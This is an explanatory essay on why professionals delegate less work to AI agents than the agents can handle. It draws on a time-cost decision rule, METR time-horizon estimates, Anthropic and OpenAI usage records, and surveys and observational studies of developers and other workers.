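# Why professionals under-delegate to AI agents: identity, supervision habits and the gap between capability and use

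## What counts as delegating too little to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, for example to run code, edit files or send messages. Most current agents run on large language models, as chatbots do. A chatbot mainly gives information and advice for a person to act on, while an agent does some of the work itself. Agents can now finish some tasks that would take a skilled professional a day or more, yet many professionals use them as assistants that they supervise closely.

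That gap may mean that people are delegating too little, or that they are right to be careful, since an agent's mistakes can be hard to spot and the person who handed over the task usually answers for the result. Low use is consistent with both explanations, so to tell which is right, one has to compare the downsides of handing over a particular task with the downsides of keeping it.

### One report, three arrangements

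Suppose an analyst at an appliance maker has to prepare a report on the European heat pump market. The job involves finding sales figures, working out which are comparable, calculating growth rates, drawing charts and writing ten pages.

In assistant-style use, the analyst asks for help with small steps, such as summarizing a trade association's annual review, writing a spreadsheet formula or making an opening paragraph clearer. The analyst decides each next step and doesn't ask the software to do the whole job, though it may be able to.

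Under step-by-step supervision, the analyst asks the agent to produce the whole report, then reviews or approves its actions one at a time. The agent proposes to download a dataset and waits, then proposes to drop two countries with incomplete figures and waits again. The agent produces most of the report, but the analyst can do little else in the meantime.

The analyst can also delegate the report by writing a brief that sets out its purpose, the countries to cover and the sources to trust, and then turning to other work. The agent picks the datasets, decides how to handle countries with patchy data and returns a draft, which the analyst checks before anyone else sees it.

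Delegation means giving an agent a task together with some authority over how to do it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish delegation from merely splitting a job into pieces, because a delegator also assigns responsibility and authority. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people unavoidably give agents some discretion, because instructions in ordinary language leave a lot open. An analyst whose brief never mentions the countries with patchy data has also delegated the decision about how to handle them, perhaps without noticing.

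Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a finer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with five roles that a user might take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate each role with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests search terms and bits of code. An approver supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions, and the agent handles the rest. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The agent's underlying model and tools stay the same throughout, so the roles differ only in how much the user is involved.

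A single scale can still mislead, because someone can delegate a lot in one respect and little in another. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of agents in work and everyday life. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the AI to carry out much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final say. Wheeler and colleagues therefore describe delegation as a mix of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. An analyst who lets an agent write all ten pages of a report but insists on settling the conclusions has delegated much of the execution but little authority, and would be mistaken for a light user if only authority were measured.

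### Disuse and misuse

Professionals under-delegate when they keep a task, or supervise it closely, even though handing it over would be better after accounting for the time and effort of briefing, checking and repair, and the harm from undetected errors. They over-delegate when they hand over a task, or check it too little, and that is a bad choice by the same measure. Both terms apply to a specific task and setting, so one person can easily under-delegate one task and over-delegate another in the same morning.

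The distinction between delegating too little and too much has a precedent in research on older kinds of automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "disuse" for the neglect or underuse of automation and "misuse" for relying on it too much. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which often occur because designers have not allowed for how rare the dangerous condition is. Some of the blame therefore lay with designers rather than operators. They also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how people will then perform.

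*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines disuse as failing to rely on an automated aid when a rational person would, because relying on it brings the larger gain or the smaller loss. Low use is therefore not always disuse. Misuse is relying on the aid when ignoring it would be better.

Their report also describes experiments in which the standard was easy to apply. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw a computer aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides. Among students who had just learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers. In a similar experiment, students saw the aid's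 answer before making their decision and tended to rely on it too much. They were wrong on 27% of the slides where the aid was wrong, and on 13% of those where it was right. The same kind of task can therefore lead to disuse or misuse, depending on when people see the machine's answer.

Dzindolet and colleagues could call the students' choice disuse because they had counted both the students' errors and the machine's, and a wrong answer from either had the same consequences. Professional work seldom comes with such a count, so a log showing that an analyst approves every action is not enough to show that the analyst is making a mistake.

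### A rule for deciding

The missing standard can be approximated with a simple sum. A person should delegate a task when

briefing time + checking time + (chance of visible failure × repair time) + (chance of undetected error × its cost) < time to do the task oneself.

A visible failure is caught by the check, so it counts as the time needed to fix it. An undetected error passes the check and does damage later, as when a wrong growth rate leads the appliance maker to build too many heat pumps. All the terms have to be in the same unit, here minutes of work, and lost money or reputation can be converted into minutes only roughly. The rule also assumes that the person's own work contains no undetected errors, a simplification that favours keeping the task.

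In an invented example, the market report takes 240 minutes by hand. Briefing an agent takes 20 minutes and a final check takes 40. A visible failure has a 25% chance of occurring and takes 180 minutes to repair, which adds 45 minutes on average. Delegating therefore takes an average of 105 minutes, before accounting for undetected errors, which occur 2% of the time. Replacing the final check with step-by-step supervision takes 150 minutes instead of 40 and cuts undetected errors to 0.5%.

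| Arrangement | Minutes before undetected errors | Total if an undetected error costs 10 hours | Total if it costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Delegation with a final check | 105 | 117 | 225 |
| Step-by-step supervision | 215 | 218 | 245 |

If an undetected error costs 10 hours, delegating the report and checking it at the end saves about two hours compared with working by hand. An analyst who supervises every step saves 22 minutes and may be satisfied with that, but is under-delegating, because a final check would have saved another 101 minutes. If an error costs 100 hours, delegating with a final check saves only 15 minutes, and supervising every step is slower than working by hand. Above 112.5 hours, the analyst should do the report by hand.

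The right amount of delegation thus depends as much on how long checking takes as on the stakes. If the final check took two hours instead of 40 minutes, the total for delegation would be 197 minutes at the lower stakes and 305 at the higher. Tomašev and colleagues list several task features that affect these totals. How easily someone can verify the result largely determines the checking time, while the task's importance and whether its effects can be undone help determine the loss from an error.

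With these numbers, close supervision never has the lowest total time, but that result is sensitive to the assumptions. If supervising the steps took 100 minutes, it would be the best choice when an undetected error meant a loss of between about 67 and 250 hours. Supervision might also catch failures early, and if that cut the average repair from 180 minutes to 60, the original 150 minutes of supervision would be worthwhile at the higher stakes, with a total of 215 minutes. If the analyst's own work carried a 1% chance of an undetected error with the same loss, the total for doing the report by hand would be 300 minutes at those stakes, more than for either way of using the agent.

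Supervision can take more time than it does here. Mittal and colleagues open their paper with a Reddit user who closely supervised most of an agent's actions because it strayed so often from the request. The process took several times longer than doing the work alone. By the rule, that user should not have continued this way. Whether it was better to take the work back or check less often depends on how serious the agent's deviations were.

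One Useful Thing's newsletter article *Management as AI superpower* gives a shorter version of the rule, based only on how long the task takes by hand, how likely the AI's output is to be good enough, and how long it takes to request, wait for and check that output. The article applies this to GDPval, an OpenAI test that compared AI models with experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking the AI's work took about an hour. GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI model when the article appeared, matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time. Someone who tried the AI first on every task and redid the failures by hand would save about three hours per task. The calculation leaves out errors that the check misses. That may be reasonable for a first draft, but much less so for a report that a company will use to plan production.

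Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, built a formal model of the same trade-off in which people make mistakes too. A worker chooses a probability *d* of handing the task to an AI system and an effort *s* to spend on checking. The worker succeeds alone with probability *p*<sub>w</sub> and the AI with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>. Checking catches a share φ(*s*) of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns to effort, and the worker redoes by hand whatever the check catches. The chance that the task ends well is then

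(1 − *d*)*p*<sub>w</sub> + *d* *p*<sub>a</sub> + *d*(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)φ(*s*)*p*<sub>w</sub>,

where the terms stand for success by hand, success by the AI at the first attempt, and an AI error that the worker catches and corrects.

The worker weighs this chance against the effort involved. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with *d*, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. If two colleagues differ only slightly in how well they check, it can therefore be rational for one to always delegate and the other never to, so a sharp difference in habits within a team is weak evidence that someone is being unreasonable.

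The model also separates the worker's stakes from the employer's. In the values that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The employer gains 14 and loses 12, and the employer's payoff includes only 0.3 of the worker's effort. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the task takes the worker 3 units of effort, and checking is ignored, the worker's payoff is 1.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating. The employer's is 6.6 if the worker does the task and 4.9 if the AI does, so the worker gains from a choice that harms the employer. Other stakes would reverse the conflict. A worker who is blamed for an agent's mistakes and gets no credit for the time it saves has good reason to keep work that the employer would want delegated. Any claim that someone delegates too little therefore has to specify whose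 payoff it uses.

### Capability, belief and permission

Studies of delegation often mix up three things: what an agent can do, what a person believes it can do, and what the person lets it do. The confusion extends to tests of agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement and capability as how well it performs on benchmarks. It notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for autonomy that models could handle but do not get in practice. The term describes the gap between what agents can do and what people let them do, but doesn't cover what people believe agents can do.

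Employers partly decide how much professionals may delegate to an agent. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from ExxonMobil that rates each agent once for what it is technically able to do and once for what the company allows. The company sets the second rating at or below the first, according to the possible harm, who would be accountable, and whether anyone could reverse the agent's actions. Zheng and colleagues count an agent's changes to a code repository as reversible and its commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. They expect most real applications to stay at levels where people carry out the work, make the decisions or supervise the agent. An engineer who approves each of an agent's actions under such a scheme may be following the company's rules and have no doubts about the agent.

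People's beliefs and self-reports are also a poor guide to what they do. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same agent for 30 minutes on a data-science task. Participants first rated how involved they usually stay when working with AI, and the researchers later rated how involved they had been in the task. Of the 12 data-science novices, seven were less involved than they had said, and none were more involved. Participants who trusted the agent more were also more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but trust had no clear relation to how complete or valid the work was. The sample is small, and the novices rated their involvement in their usual work but were observed on an unfamiliar task, so some of the mismatch may reflect a sensible change of approach. Still,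 asking professionals in a survey how willing they are to delegate may reveal little about how much they delegate.

The distinction also helps identify the cause of under-delegation. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, identified three kinds of error. People may not realise that they can choose between automated and manual work. They may misjudge how well one of the options would serve them, a mistaken belief that better information might correct. Or they may knowingly choose the option with the worse expected outcome.

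That last kind is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what counts as part of the outcome. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who expected automation to make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who stayed more involved finished less of the task but understood their work better (correlations of −0.59 and 0.73). The rule in minutes leaves out both fulfilment and understanding. An analyst who must defend the heat-pump report before the board next week might reasonably spend the extra two hours writing it themselves.

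## How far does actual use fall short of what agents can do?

The best-known measure of what agents can do without help comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from the time a person needs, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, argues that length is a useful guide to difficulty because agents often have more trouble stringing together many actions than carrying out any one of them.

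In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

### What a 50% chance is worth

Delegating professional work to an agent with a 50% chance of success can still save time if failures are easy to see. Suppose a job takes 27 hours by hand, and handing it to an agent takes an hour of briefing and three hours of checking. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the whole job by hand, delegating takes 17.5 hours on average, a saving of 9.5 hours. If the check catches only half of the failures, one attempt in four ends in an undetected error, and delegating is worthwhile only if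 each such error causes less than 65 hours of extra work. METR can tell which attempts failed because it chose tasks with checkable answers, but a professional who delegates a market forecast may have to wait a year to learn whether it was right.

Someone who can't check an agent's work well needs it to succeed more often, and agents reach higher success rates only on shorter tasks. In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 14 hours 30 minutes, but an 80% success rate only on tasks that take 1 hour 3 minutes. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 90% figure would be about 14 minutes. That estimate is rough because the curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks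 taking a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so the curve is least reliable in that range.

The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For a 27-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours, all of it longer than a working day.

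Ordinary work differs from METR's checkable tasks, which is a bigger problem for comparing capability with use. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models, including the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

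OpenAI has published success rates for agents on its researchers' real tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They do much better at checking on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon (the task length at which agents succeed half the time) of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

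*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same comparison at 80% success and finds a far larger gap. It puts the best model as of 1 September at 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of model capability, so the ratio deserves little weight. The 12-minute figure comes from actual work, which makes it a sensible starting point for a manager at OpenAI who wants four in five tasks done properly the first time. Some real requests may be impossible for anyone to complete as written, which would make agents look less capable than they are.

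### Anthropic's record of agents at work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is an unusually detailed account of how much freedom people give agents. It draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest come from the interface through which other companies build on Claude, where the researchers could examine only single actions, known as tool calls, such as running a command. They sampled 998,481 of these. Claude classified the material because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

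Their main measure is the length of a turn, which runs from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

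It then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic offers two likely reasons: the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

Experienced Claude Code users let it work without approving each action more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. According to Anthropic, newcomers have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something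 goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

These curves may exaggerate the effect of experience on a person. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run. They may also have had harder projects, which Anthropic suggests as another possible reason for the extra interruptions.

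People were involved in 87% of tool calls from other companies' software on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. One would expect the opposite if people matched their supervision to the difficulty of the work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Its validation showed that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds.

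### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that its findings point to a significant deployment overhang, meaning that agents can do more than they are used for. Part of its evidence is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, since the first measures a person's time and the second measures the agent's. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so the longest turns could already involve tasks at the limit of what the model can do.

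METR's tests also have no user to answer questions and no real consequences. In Claude Code, the agent often ends a turn itself. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and a turn that ends with a sensible question after 45 seconds is little evidence of whether the user trusts the agent. The authors write in a footnote that they do not try to reason across the two measures, but they conclude in the main text that the measures together suggest agents get less latitude than they can handle.

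Anthropic has better arguments than that comparison. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined how long agents ran. This is decent evidence that something else was holding the agents back, at least for the most ambitious users. Users' caution may not have been the reason. Anthropic also mentions product improvements and more ambitious projects, and someone who has no five-hour task to hand over this week isn't under-delegating.

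The other argument for an overhang comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But an improving agent needs less help, so the figures would look the same if staff had intervened only as often as necessary all along. Showing an overhang would require evidence that the August sessions would have gone just as well with fewer interventions.

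### What users think AI could do

Anthropic's Economic Index for June 2026 adds people's own estimates. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users from April and linked their answers to up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. About 9,700 people remained after Anthropic excluded those with fewer than five sessions.

The Index compares several measures of "exposure", the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. Theoretical exposure is the share that a large language model could do in principle. Observed exposure is the share that Anthropic already sees people doing with Claude. Reported exposure, a new measure, is the share of their own work that people say AI could do entirely on its own today. For example, if a hypothetical occupation has 20 standard tasks, of which a language model could in principle do 16 and five appear in Claude's records, its theoretical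 exposure is 80% and its observed exposure is 25%. A market analyst in that occupation might report 50%.

Reported exposure usually falls between the other two. The gap between 25% and 50% isn't a reliable measure of the work that the analyst could hand over but doesn't, because observed exposure describes an occupation through the use of one company's products, and the survey reached people who use AI more than most of their colleagues. Few people do every task on their occupation's list. Reported exposure also reflects only what people believe AI can do, and doesn't account for whether checking the result would take longer than doing the work.

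People with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations. Experienced people were especially likely to mention building trust and managing others. They may see flaws in AI's work that a beginner misses, or they may have different tasks, since a senior analyst spends more time with clients and less on spreadsheets. They may also underrate AI. Anthropic did not test whether AI could do the tasks, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

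Anthropic calculated each survey respondent's automation share, the share of sessions in which the person handed Claude a task with little further input. People with higher shares tended to give higher estimates of what AI can do. They also tended to be more optimistic about its effect over the next year on all six aspects of work in the survey (pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact), especially pay and finding a job. They were more likely to feel that AI had made their skills more valuable, and they reported learning from it at about the same rate as everyone else.

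Delegating may have taught these people what AI can do, or enthusiasts may delegate more to begin with. The link between delegating and optimism held when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough proxy for enthusiasm. Optimism also doesn't show that delegating worked well, because someone who delegates too much and hasn't yet noticed the errors would be optimistic too.

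The sample limits all of these results. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Only 12% were women, whose automation share was 7.3 percentage points below men's even within similar occupations. Anthropic also left out infrequent users, so the survey includes few of the people most likely to be delegating too little.

### One blog post, two ways of working

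A comparison in the same report bears more directly on under-delegation. Anthropic classified sessions by what they produced, then compared Claude Code with two other products combined: the ordinary chat window and Cowork, an agent for general office work. The median blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code.

The gap extends beyond blog posts. Anthropic had Claude rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much users left to its judgment in each session. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average across all sessions. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code sessions used Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used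 the mid-range Sonnet models. So people with access to similar models, making similar requests, delegate different amounts depending on the product they use.

This suggests that users haven't carefully worked out how much to delegate, but it doesn't show that the 13-round writers are making a mistake. If a round takes three minutes, they spend 39 minutes on a post, and a single prompt is better only if writing it and fixing the result takes less than that. Someone who drafts blog posts in a coding tool may already have old posts and a style guide for the agent to read, while someone in a chat window may still be working out what to argue. Anthropic did not assign people to products at random, and its figures don't cover the quality of the posts or how much people rewrote them afterwards.

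People were also more closely involved when the work was better paid. In sessions on tasks from higher-wage occupations, they took 1.53 times as many turns as in sessions on tasks from lower-wage occupations, even though Claude also produced 1.34 times as much per turn.

### Outside Anthropic

Developers who build agents for other people also limit how long they run without human intervention. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then concentrated on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems with data on this question, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. With so few systems, the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way from sampling alone. Research prototypes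 ran for considerably longer.

The teams chose these limits. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent worked within it. One such agent helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up coverage, reviewing medical necessity and then identifying risks. Its developers learn about mistakes late, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The one team that let its agent explore freely did so only in a sealed-off environment with rigorous automated tests. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the developers' main problem, and that developers gave up some capability to make their agents more reliable.

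A ten-step limit is therefore part of the product, and the professional who uses it may never have had the option of delegating more. The study is also a year old, a long time in the development of agents, and relies on the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating its percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

A more recent case study, *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), describes a vendor's agent system working on two banking software platforms. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request, with a median of two. Their role had shifted towards steering, clarifying and reviewing.

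Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a late-April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in the previous year's survey, and that 37% used them daily, up from 14%. Supervision remained close, with 63% rarely or never letting agents run entirely on autopilot and 60% blocking them from changing a system without approval.

A team can evidently adopt agents widely and still give them little autonomy. Worry about accuracy didn't keep people from using agents. Among software architects, 52% used them daily and 80% had concerns about accuracy, compared with 40% and 61% of full-stack developers. The year-on-year comparison needs care because the share of respondents who used no AI assistance also rose, from 14% to 21%, which may mean that the smaller spring survey reached a different mix of people. "Autopilot" is also a demanding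 standard. A developer who delegates a feature, leaves the agent alone for an hour and reviews the finished code might well answer "rarely".

### OpenAI in autumn 2026

OpenAI's staff probably have as few obstacles to delegation as anyone, because they have early access to strong models and large budgets for running them. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* measured use by the amount of text that models generated for active users. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 56-fold in the research department and 13-fold in the legal department. By June 2026, the average lawyer or recruiter there produced more than 85% of that text with Codex, OpenAI's agent, rather than with a chatbot.

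In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers who use agents throughout the day, often several at once. The company also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Mink reports in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that agents across the research operation ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) overstated this by describing it as more than three days of research output, since an agent can run all afternoon and produce nothing useful.

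Still, assuming an eight-hour workday, the figure means about 25 hours of agent activity per person per day. Nobody could approve every action in that much work unless the agents spent most of the time waiting for computations to finish. So at least some professionals moved well beyond step-by-step supervision within a year.

Even OpenAI's researchers keep some kinds of work for themselves. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity by phase of research, from choosing directions to communicating results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers assigned agents longer and more complex tasks between January and August, but rarely had them do high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. This fits METR's finding that agents are weaker at work that calls for judgment.

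OpenAI's example is a poor guide to how much a hospital or an accountancy firm should delegate. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run agents that use as much as $23,000 worth of computing a day, which few employers would pay for. OpenAI also sells the product, and heavy use is not evidence that each task was worth delegating.

### From low use to under-delegation

Comparing 27 hours with 45 seconds makes the gap look far larger than it is, because the numbers measure different things on different tasks. A good deal of close supervision looks reasonable when the horizon is two or three hours in real research, or 12 minutes for someone who needs 80% success. The evidence that people could delegate more is indirect, and comes mainly from how much delegation varies with the product and with experience when the models are similar.

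None of these sources measures every term in the decision rule. Usage logs rarely record how long someone spent checking the result in another window, what went wrong a month later or how long the job would have taken by hand. These gaps can also hide over-delegation, since nobody knows how many of the fully auto-approved sessions needed closer review.

Usage logs also omit tasks that people never gave to an agent. In Stack Overflow's survey, 41% of respondents did not use agents at work. To find out whether these people delegate too little, researchers have to ask them or watch them work.

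## How do professionals describe the way they use agents?

In August 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the strongest models available, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that staff used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it.

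The low figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, which asked what percentage of their work people "could currently fully delegate to Claude", not how reluctant they were to delegate it. Respondents answered in bands of 20 percentage points, and the survey did not define "fully". Anthropic acknowledges that some respondents may have counted only tasks that need no checking, while others may have included tasks that need a light check. Stack Overflow's question about "autopilot" had the same weakness.

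The word "could" also means that the answers reflect what people believe Claude can do. Someone who answers 15% and delegates all of that 15% isn't holding back any work they think Claude could handle. To detect reluctance, Anthropic would also have had to ask how much work people did delegate in full, which the survey didn't.

### Why Anthropic's staff hand work over or keep it

In the interviews, people said they gave Claude work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, or so unimportant that untidy code would do no harm. They also gave it simple problems in areas they didn't know well. They tended to do very short jobs themselves (one engineer drew the line at about ten minutes), along with jobs that depended on unwritten knowledge of the team's code, which would take too long to explain. These reasons closely match the terms of the decision rule, though people can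 consider the right factors and still misjudge how large each one is.

Boredom isn't part of the rule, but interviewees were happiest to hand over repetitive work. On average, survey respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. They would have enjoyed the other 56%, so enjoying a task evidently didn't stop them from using Claude for it, though it may have affected how much of it they left to Claude.

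Respondents also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, such as building interactive dashboards, wouldn't have happened otherwise. Even a mediocre dashboard may be worth the time it takes to brief an agent when the alternative is no dashboard.

High-level planning mostly stayed with people, as did design decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. Interviewees said this boundary kept shifting, and Anthropic's records of its staff's Claude Code sessions support this. Between February and August 2025, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of usage. The average longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Some of that change may reflect Claude's improvement over the same months.

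One engineer compared learning to trust agents with learning to use Google Maps, at first only for unknown routes, then for the last stretch of half-familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute. The comparison describes well how the habit forms, but it gives less reason to think the trust is deserved, because a driver learns within the hour that a route was bad, while a flaw in code can stay hidden for months.

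Some engineers used Claude for work outside their own field to save time, while others kept to familiar work, where they could check the results. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which someone with less experience might have accepted. Another engineer occasionally solved a problem by hand to stay sharp, even when Claude could certainly have done it. This takes longer, but the extra time may be worthwhile if it keeps the engineer able to catch Claude's mistakes.

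Respondents gave their names, and about half had answered a general call in the company's Slack channels. This probably skewed the results towards people who like Claude or wanted to seem to, so a dislike of AI is unlikely to explain why they reported so little full delegation.

### Feeling in charge and being in charge

For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) then had Claude interview 1,250 professionals outside the company for 10 to 15 minutes each about their use of AI tools in general. The sample consisted of 1,000 people from a wide range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work.

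Of those interviewed, 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks (augmentation), and 35% said it mainly did tasks directly (automation). Anthropic's records of Claude use were more evenly split, at 47% augmentation and 49% automation. People seem to overestimate how involved they are.

However, the interview figure is a share of people and the figure from the records is a share of tasks, so the two can differ even if everyone describes their habits accurately. For example, if everyone brings the same number of tasks to AI, and the 65% who see AI mainly as a collaborator hand over 40% of their tasks while the other 35% hand over 65% of theirs, then people hand over 49% of all tasks. Anthropic offers further explanations: the two samples differ, and people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, use other companies' products for other tasks, or describe their habits inaccurately.

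The creative professionals provide better evidence that people describe their own use of AI inaccurately. All 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, and many then described AI making creative decisions. One artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control.

In the general sample, people tended to keep tasks they saw as central to their profession and hand over routine ones. One educator always wrote their own lesson plans. Anthropic interprets this pattern as protecting professional identity. But routine tasks are often also the easiest to explain and check, so people who cared only about saving time might divide their work in much the same way.

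Anthropic recruited its participants through crowdworking platforms, whose users are probably more comfortable with software than most of their colleagues. The participants also knew they were telling an AI what they thought of AI, which may have made some of them more polite.

### Watching developers work

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, relied less on people's own descriptions. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience use coding agents on tasks they chose themselves. The developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The researchers also surveyed 99 experienced developers. The "vibe" in the title refers to vibe coding, which means trusting an agent's code without reviewing it carefully.

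None of the 13 participants worked that way. Two had written plans of about 70 steps with an agent's help, but they never let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time. The typical participant averaged 1.8 steps per prompt. In the survey, developers said they changed the agent's code about half the time.

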